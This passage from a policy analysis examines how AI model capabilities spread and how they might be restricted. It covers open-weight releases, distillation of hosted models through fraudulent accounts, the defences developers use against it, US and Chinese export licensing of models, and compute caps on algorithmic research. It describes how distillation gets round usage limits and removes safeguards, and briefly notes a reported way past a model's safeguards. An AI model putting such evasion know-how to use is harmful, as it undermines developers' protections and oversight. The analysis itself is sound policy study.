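| Slow copying | No | Partly | Before release, copying the weights requires a theft or a leak |
| Slow rediscovery | No | Partly | Individuals can't train an equivalent, but rival firms soon can |
| Separability | No | Partly | Hosting serves most customers, but not those who need their own copy |
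| Visible evasion | No | Yes | Private use is hidden, but a public release is not |
| Consent of holders | No | Partly | Firms that are behind gain most from publishing |
| Legal authority | Partly | Partly | Each government can bind only those within its reach |

An agreement among the leading publishers would be easy to monitor, because a public release is obvious. But the other members would discover a breach only when it was too late to reverse, and the agreement would also have to include newcomers. In December 2026 Raschka put Amazon's open-weight Ergo model 177 days behind the leading hosted models, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every developer ahead of Amazon had stopped publishing and Amazon had not, people who rely on downloads would have been about 12 weeks further behind.

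## Copying a model by training on its answers

A developer that keeps its weights secret usually still sells the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil another developer's model in breach of its terms of service.

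### How distillation works

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) distilled one of Alibaba's Qwen models into another. Jiang had a 14-billion-parameter model, the "teacher", answer 10,000 questions: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter "student" on the questions and answers, which made it more likely to answer as the teacher did. Jiang estimates that a few thousand answers from a commercial service cost tens of dollars.

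The student learns what the teacher's answers show. If the teacher writes out each step of a calculation, the student learns to work through similar steps. It learns little about subjects the questions didn't cover. The answers also reveal little about how the developer built the teacher, so a rival that relies on distillation has to collect new answers whenever a better model comes out.

The student model must also be fairly capable already. Jiang deliberately started with one that could follow instructions, and someone had already paid to pre-train it.

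Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. The student learns only from the teacher's answers, so it doesn't copy a filter that runs outside the teacher, and a rival can remove any refusals before training. The student doesn't see the blocked answers either, but it can still learn general skills, such as programming, that people can use to do harm.

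### An experiment with a small mathematics model

Many developers show customers only part of a model's calculations, partly to make the model harder to copy. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps.

They started with a Qwen3 model of 600 million parameters that solved 4.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on similar problems raised its score to 44.6 per cent, and this improved model became the teacher. The student started from the original model and tried to recover the improvement:

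share recovered = (student's score − original score) ÷ (teacher's score − original score)

Before picking a token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary (151,936 for Qwen3). Some hosted services show customers the top 5 or 20 scores. In two of the set-ups, the student trained on the scores the teacher produced as it processed the questions, but not on any of the teacher's solutions. In the third, it trained on 2,000 worked solutions.

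| What the student learned from | Student's test score | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the top token scores | 8.8% | 12% |
| The scores of all tokens | 26.9% | 56% |
| Complete worked solutions | 43.0% | 96% |

The most useful material was thus the ordinary text that any customer would receive, so a developer that hides the scores but sells worked solutions protects very little. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because the 2,000 solutions come to a few megabytes of text at most, while the model's weights take up about 1.2 gigabytes.

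The exact percentages apply only to this experiment. When Nie and colleagues repeated it with a programming model, the student recovered 46 per cent from the top scores, 44 per cent from all the scores and 100 per cent from complete answers. Complete answers worked best in both experiments, but seeing all the scores rather than only the top ones helped only in mathematics.

The experiment also made copying easier, because the student began as an exact copy of the model from which the teacher was made and only had to recover the effect of one short round of fine-tuning. A rival copying a leading model has to start from a different and probably weaker one. Nie and colleagues leave open how much capability passes between models of different families or sizes. The original model's 4 per cent may also partly reflect answers in the wrong format, in which case some of the recovered capability was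 only better formatting. The experiment therefore does not show that a rival could recover 96 per cent of the capability of a model like Claude.

### Anthropic's allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each presumably a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

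These are one company's figures, based on records that outsiders can't check. Anthropic said it had identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses and other details of the requests, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. Fox News asked all three developers for comment and had received no reply when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. A day after the announcement, Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against them, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026).

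OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated it in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports a June letter in which Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so either the traffic grew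 sharply over the summer or Anthropic had missed much of it in June.

The September report named seven developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days, and 3.4 million for Z.ai. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Some of Alibaba's use was reportedly ordinary engineering work, so a count of exchanges may overstate how much text went into training.

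The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the general accusation that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and think the Chinese government probably knew. China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the claims to hold back China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

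The advisory contains at least one error. It lists the American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong.

### Laws and sanctions

In June 2026 American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The main bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains. A House committee approved the bill 43 to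 0 in April, but in mid-November Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The government could also act without a new law by using the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the administration listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but the stated reason was suspected chip smuggling, which Alibaba denies (Hindustan Times, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*).

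Any law restricting distillation needs a definition that separates forbidden distillation from normal use. A bill introduced in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop that definition with industry, and write voluntary standards for preventing forbidden distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Defences

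Identity checks are the most direct defence, because a developer can't refuse a rival it doesn't recognise. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China and has tightened its checks on some types of account. The checks also have to cover companies that resell access, and they take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy. They can't control what a genuine customer later does with saved answers.

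Limits on use have a similar drawback. The accounts in the February allegations averaged about 700 exchanges each, over weeks to months. Someone who programs with Claude every day could easily need more than that, so a limit strict enough to prevent distillation would drive away good customers.

Developers can also change the answers themselves. Jiang tested nine ways of doing this and trained a new student on each set of altered answers. Rewording the answers had almost no effect. Replacing 30 per cent of them with wrong ones barely changed the student's mathematics and programming scores, although its conversation got somewhat worse. Removing the reasoning and leaving only the final answer cut the mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent. It did not reduce the programming score, presumably because a finished program contains most of what a student needs to learn.

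Jiang compared each student with one trained on unaltered answers. A small difference could mean that the defence failed, or that the student had little to learn from the teacher anyway. The second is quite plausible for programming because the student was already a capable model. But Jiang's imitator did not filter out bad answers, so a more careful one would probably do better.

Hiding a model's reasoning looks worthwhile for mathematics, but it makes the model less useful to people who want to check its work. It may also fail. According to Infobae, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot obtained some of Claude's reasoning despite protections against this.

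The security agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for customers suspected of distilling the model. This spares most customers and would let a developer spoil far more than 30 per cent of a suspect's answers. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

Jiang notes that a distiller's request looks just like anyone else's, so detection depends on patterns across many requests. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow skill. It says it caught MiniMax this way before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could then close the accounts, but it could not take back the answers MiniMax had already collected.

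Stronger defences can still lead a rival to copy a less advanced model. Z.ai reportedly tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, found its defences too hard to get past, and switched to the older Opus 4.6.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The security agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. But neither estimates how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", although the company could not measure them precisely.

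Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Its February announcement was also an argument for chip export controls, as noted in a memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai. If Chinese developers advanced by copying, their success is weaker evidence that the controls have failed. Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a fair complaint about its conduct, but it is irrelevant to whether Moonshot's models would be worse without Claude.

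These exchanges contain too little text to replace pre-training. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million in the February allegations would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of what K2-Horizon trained on, and Alibaba's 151 million to nearly 2 per cent. That average is a guess, and long programming sessions could use far more, but Chinese developers still needed chips, data and skilled engineers to build the models they were improving.

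However, a small amount of text can matter a lot late in training. Klein argues that distillation captures the results of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for success at difficult tasks. A developer that copies these results avoids much of the trial and error. The mathematics experiment used only 2,000 solutions, which suggests that a model may need little text to learn a narrow skill.

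The developers' behaviour suggests that they value the answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But a company may collect cheap data just because it helps a little, and other developers do this too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to produce early training data.

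Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, but this doesn't show how much distillation contributed to their progress, because slower independent development could produce the same lag. A good test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, but only the developers could do this at full scale. Distillation has probably shortened the lag in programming and in tasks that require a series of actions, the areas Anthropic says the companies targeted, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the core of their progress.

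### How a hosted model's answers meet the eight conditions

These scores are for restrictions that aim to keep large Chinese developers from training on an American model that is on general sale.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | Partly | Answers are only text, but building a capable student takes many chips |
| Few holders | No | Every customer receives answers |
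| Slow copying | No | Collecting answers is quick and cheap, and nobody can recall them |
| Slow rediscovery | Partly | Rivals can develop similar skills themselves, but at greater cost |
| Separability | No | Rivals want the same answers that customers pay for |
| Visible evasion | Partly | Large campaigns leave patterns, but small ones may not |
| Consent of holders | Partly | Developers object, but customers and resellers may not |
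| Legal authority | Partly | A developer can close accounts, but has little legal power over firms in China |

Answers are much less separable than weights. A developer can sell answers that reveal less, for example by leaving out the reasoning, but this makes them less useful to everybody.

Defences can slow distillation and make it more expensive, but they can't stop a well-funded company from doing it while the model is on sale to the public. Small groups gain much less from distilling a model directly, because they can't train a strong student model themselves and can download a strong model instead. They benefit indirectly when a company like Moonshot or Z.ai distils a hosted model and then publishes the weights of its own model.

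A developer can prevent almost all distillation by keeping a model internal or limiting it to a few customers it knows well. Rivals then can't collect the model's answers until it goes on general sale. MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that they would start soon afterwards, so the developer delays them by roughly the length of the private period and gives up the sales it would have made in that time.

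## Government licences for exporting models

A developer can decide whether to publish a model and whom to serve, unless a government requires a licence. Licensing is fairly simple for chips, because an exporter ships a physical object across a border. For a model, the government has to decide whether the export is the weights file, the use of the model over the internet, or the know-how behind it.

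The United States applied export controls to the model file in January 2025 and to use of the model in June 2026. China's October 2026 draft covers the file and the know-how, but not use over the internet.

| Activity | American rule, January 2025 | American letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending weights to a foreign company | Covered, with exceptions | Covered | Covered |
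| Letting foreign customers use a hosted model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Giving a foreign company the training methods | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Publishing weights | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear for a first release |

### The American control on weights, January 2025

The control on weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have capped chip exports. The rule's official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful hacking operations.

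BIS created a new category of controlled item for the weights, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. According to an analysis on Mondaq (2025), it covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including any later fine-tuning, but not necessarily a model's architecture or code. The threshold was about 38 times the estimated number of operations used to pre-train K2-Horizon. BIS did not think any existing model had reached the threshold, but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

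Sending such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. The only exception was for companies that were headquartered in approved countries and met certification and reporting conditions. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a French developer using Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to send its own model to India. In guidance described by Faegre Drinker, BIS warned American cloud companies that a foreign firm's American subsidiary might get around the rule by having a model trained in the United States and then receiving the weights.

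Published weights were exempt. This makes sense for weights that anybody can already download, since a licence would restrict nobody. But it also meant that a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights, which is irreversible.

Two more exemptions followed from the first. A developer could fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without needing a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. A hosted model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best published one, as measured by BIS in training operations. If the Chinese company Moonshot had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every hosted American model below that figure would apparently have become exempt, including any that performed better than Moonshot's.

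Shortly before companies had to comply with the rule in May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026. The control on weights was in the regulations for 22 months, but nobody had to obey it, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

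The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. The letter required export licences for Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the method found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any special method. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government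 had by then given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's account.

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), sets out the two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia.

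The second ground is an odd basis for a rule that also applied to Canadians. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual reason for concern.

It is also unclear what the letter controlled. American law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not name one. The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind of model in mind. The letter also treated answering a foreigner's request over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's own advice on cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's powers.

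Anthropic could comply at short notice only by switching both models off for everyone. An online service may know a customer's payment card and internet address, but neither reveals citizenship, so the service cannot use them to tell an Indian engineer in Ohio from any other user there.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Fable 5 returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Boston 25 News reports that the restrictions were later lifted.

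The episode shows that a government can restrict access to a hosted model much faster than it can restrict copies of one. Anthropic had deployed Fable to what it called "hundreds of millions of people", but it could withdraw the model the same evening because all of them used it through Anthropic's servers. The government could also reverse its decision 19 days later with little technical work.

But a developer can control access only as precisely as it knows its customers. The second letter relied on a list of approved organisations, which is much easier to check than every user's nationality. Even a list can't exclude someone who uses an approved customer's account, and Anthropic's distillation allegations suggest that rivals would try. Withdrawing one model also doesn't deny attackers a capability that other models offer. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, an attacker who needed only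 that ability could have switched to it.

### China's draft of 16 October 2026

China's Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an export-control catalogue that dates from 2001. Exporting a "prohibited" technology is illegal, and exporting a "restricted" one requires a licence. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold.

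One of the new restricted entries covers the core technology of large models. (Separate entries cover models trained on sensitive Chinese data.) A model comes under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter that examined the draft closely, reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.
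- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above this size: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and a related Qwen model with 2.4 trillion.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world. The ranking can concern overall performance, a special skill, safety, training efficiency or how many requests users send, and the draft does not say whose ranking counts.

The control covers much more than the American rule does. Besides weights, it includes important checkpoints (saved states from training), source code, architecture, and techniques for training a model or running it faster. An engineer who sent a foreign partner only the training techniques could need a licence.

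*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, compares four ways a Chinese company can offer a restricted model abroad. If the company runs the model in China and foreigners use it over the internet, it needs no licence for the model. If it gives a foreign customer the weights, it needs a licence even if it keeps the intellectual property. Running the model in its own data centre abroad also counts as an export, but the ministries may approve this automatically. Putting a lightweight version on phones or laptops is exempt, though nobody has defined how light it must be.

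Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is also exempt. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its published weights would need no licence. It is less clear how the rule treats new models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists "open-sourced technologies" among the cases that might get automatic authorisation. Authorisation would be unnecessary if publishing never required approval, so a developer may have to apply before a first release, even if the ministries always approve. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

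The Commerce Ministry says the draft is meant to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by "non-state actors". The exemptions serve that purpose poorly, because a criminal can use a published model without supervision, and the draft makes publishing a model easier than selling it privately to a foreign bank. The exemptions are better suited to protecting Chinese companies' technical secrets, and ChinaTalk classifies this part of the draft as serving that purpose. A developer reveals little of its method by selling a model's answers, and a paper it has already published contains no secrets to protect.

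### Whether China has adopted the draft

Consultation closed on 15 November, and there appears to be no public report that the ministries have adopted the new entries. Akin's analysis, dated 20 November, still describes them as a proposal, but this is weak evidence because the text refers to the 15 November deadline as upcoming and may have been written earlier.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement also covers exports already under way, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register if it sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control.

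The third case would have applied to Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities had to use a security review to reverse that deal. Under the draft, they could refuse an export licence instead.

Registration mainly shows the government what companies are sending abroad before it decides what to restrict. It is not a licence and doesn't by itself stop an export. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares with its own foreign branches.

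### Designing a model to stay below a threshold

A parameter limit is the easiest of the three Chinese tests to avoid, because the developer chooses the number of parameters before training. A company planning a model of 2.1 trillion parameters could build one of 1.9 trillion and probably lose little. Alibaba would lose more by staying under the limit, since it announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

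The limit also misses some important models. According to ChinaTalk, no Z.ai model had reached 2 trillion parameters by October. That includes GLM-5.3, whose release Z.ai had delayed because it was so good at hacking.

The parameter test does catch models that the FLOP test misses. Many Chinese developers use designs like K2-Horizon's, in which only a small part of the network works on any one token. The name of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model suggests that about 95 billion of its parameters are active at a time. By the approximation used earlier:

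tokens needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion

That is about ten times as much text as K2-Horizon trained on. A developer could make a very large and capable model this way and stay far below 10²⁶ FLOP. The American rule had only the FLOP test, so it would not have covered such a model.

The top-ten test is harder to design around, because a developer can't easily make a model worse on every ranking and still sell it. But according to Akin's summary, the ranking applies "at the time of export". A model that nobody outside the company has tested has no public ranking, so its weights might leave China before the test could apply. The ministries could close this gap by requiring tests before export, or by choosing whichever ranking suits them. The second option would make the rule hard to evade, but also hard for an honest company to follow.

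### How the three designs meet the eight conditions

These scores apply to the goal of keeping foreign companies and governments from getting the capabilities of the licensing country's best models. The Chinese draft is scored as if it were in force.

| Condition | American control on weights | June 2026 letter | Chinese draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | No | Partly | No |
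| Few holders | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Slow copying | No | Partly | No |
| Slow rediscovery | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Separability | Yes | No | Partly |
| Visible evasion | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Consent of holders | Partly | No | Partly |
| Legal authority | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The letter comes closer to meeting the first and third conditions because foreigners could use the models only through Anthropic's own servers and never received the weights, although they could keep the answers and train on them. It falls furthest short on separability because American and foreign customers wanted the same answers from the same service, whereas a control on weights lets a developer keep selling answers to both.

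The Chinese draft is rated only "partly" for few holders because it covers know-how as well as files. Few companies have the weights of a leading model, but many engineers know how their employer trains one, and the authorities would rarely find out if one of them told someone else.

The letter's legal authority is doubtful for the reasons Mayer Brown gives. The control on weights looks legally safer, since a file at least leaves the country. Woodward and Rogoyski note that dropping the Diffusion Rule left the underlying powers intact, so a later administration could restore the control.

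### What licensing costs the country that imposes it

When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule burdened industry, "stifled American innovation" and caused diplomatic tension with countries in the second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A new administration gave these reasons for discarding its predecessor's policy, and no one had yet lost a sale because of the part of the rule on weights.

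The June letter did more visible harm. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually without a contractual right to compensation. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, new releases would almost stop, because no developer can yet prevent all such flaws. That may well be true of the standard Anthropic describes, but the government had not published any standard.

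Woodward and Rogoyski compare the likely long-term effect of export licences with what happened in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, together spending tens of billions of dollars, because none of them fully trusted American assurances. The comparison is a good guide to what other governments will want, but a weaker guide to what they can do. A navigation system remains useful for many years, while a leading AI model falls behind within months, and most countries can't afford to keep training new ones.

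Customers that lose access to a model will probably switch suppliers. A company that lost access to Fable in June could download GLM-5.2, which came out the same month. A licence that only one country requires can send customers to that country's main rival, which gains the revenue and influence.

China would face the same problem in reverse. Its developers have won foreign users largely by publishing their weights, and Z.ai also sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's. Running a restricted model on those services would count as an export under the draft, and the automatic approval for a company's own data centres abroad might not cover it. Foreign users who have already downloaded Kimi K3 would depend on Chinese licences only for later models.

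## Algorithmic insights

China's draft licensing rules cover training methods as well as model weights. Methods are harder to restrict than weights, and how much harder depends on whether the secret is an idea, a recipe or experience.

### Ideas, recipes and experience

An algorithmic insight may fit into one sentence. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text, but it favoured the bigger model too much. In March 2022 Google's laboratory DeepMind published a correction, known as Chinchilla: as the budget grows, model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this correction cut the computing needed for a typical notable model of 2023 by a factor of 3.7.

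A recipe is the long list of settings that make an idea work, such as how far each adjustment moves the weights and how much text it uses. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because of such details. For example, its developers tested small models and left some parameters out of their count. Gundlach and colleagues also had trouble with settings. They found it almost impossible to train larger models with SGD, an older adjustment method, when they used big batches of text, although other researchers have got SGD to work nearly as well as the usual method.

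Teams learn from experience which ideas will still work in a very large training run and what to do when the run goes wrong. Scher cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas work well in small experiments but badly in large ones.

An idea is the hardest of the three to keep secret, because one conversation can give it away. A recipe is mostly documents and code, which a developer can guard much as it guards weights, but the files are far too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect them. Experience is difficult to steal, but the developer loses it when the employee who has it leaves.

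### How soon others matched withheld methods

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sixteen months later, in July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1, described its performance as comparable to GPT-4's, and explained at length how it had trained the model. But Meta presumably spent much of that time getting chips and data ready, and it didn't need to use the same method as OpenAI.

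Reasoning models are a cleaner example. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company disclosed the basic idea of using reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and reported that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It kept the details of the training method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

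On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and method. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program checks which are correct. The model is then adjusted to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 per cent for the December version of o1.

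OpenAI's lead lasted about four months from the o1 preview, plus however long it had been using the method privately. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which may account for some of R1's ability. But DeepSeek had already published the central training method in February 2024, and Moonshot described a similar approach in the same week that R1 came out. OpenAI had also given competitors valuable information by showing that the approach worked, as the United States did when it used the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.

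DeepSeek's paper even described two failed approaches, which rivals would normally have to learn about by running their own experiments. But secrecy may work better than these examples suggest, because outsiders don't know about withheld methods that nobody has matched.

### Unpublished papers and departing staff

In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had since begun delaying its most strategic generative AI papers by six months. Scher thinks that if leading developers neither published nor leaked their methods, everyone else would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind.

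DeepSeek and the K2 Team publish their methods for much the same reasons that developers publish weights, and each paper reduces the value of the methods that other developers keep secret.

Employees also take methods with them when they leave. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, several of them to start AI companies. In July 2025 Meta appointed Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on o1 at OpenAI, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids engineers from taking files or disclosing secrets, but they still remember which approaches failed.

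### How much hardware it takes to find an insight

A rival that can't get existing insights may still rediscover them, or find better ones, if it has enough hardware for the experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures how much hardware past discoveries took. It covers 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the combined speed of the chips if that paper gave enough information.

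| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Less than 0.1 |
| PTD-P, a way to split training across many chips | 2021 | Negligible | About 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do a standard calculation | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Predicting several tokens at once (Meta) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | Unknown |

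Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these nine do the same calculation more efficiently, so a short test can show that they work, although the test may need hundreds of chips.

Either a cap of eight H100s per researcher or developer or a cap on total FLOP at the level of GPT-2's training run, about 10²¹, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

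Barnett's list gives a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 14 of those needed no more than eight H100s. Ten of the 13 without a figure used more than 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about a year to perform 10²³ FLOP, so a cap of eight would at least have delayed several of these. But even if it had prevented all ten, 17 of the 36 innovations, nearly half, would still have been possible.

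The more serious problem is that most of the innovations that used little compute are old. All eight from 2024 used more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven used at least 60 times that much. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

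Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so finding these ideas took more computing than the figures show. But researchers under a cap would probably waste less computing and choose research that needs less of it. The study does not cover the methods of closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or anything used after pre-training. This excludes the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1, which is as beneficial as a tenfold increase in pre-training, according to one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues.

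### Insights that pay off mainly at scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally, but some matter far more than others. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each one saves, and found that the answer depends on the size of the training run. They define the gain from a new method as:

gain at C = C ÷ (FLOP the new method needs to match the old method trained with C)

If the gain is 2 for every value of C, the new method always halves the computing needed. If the gain rises with C, large developers benefit more than small ones.

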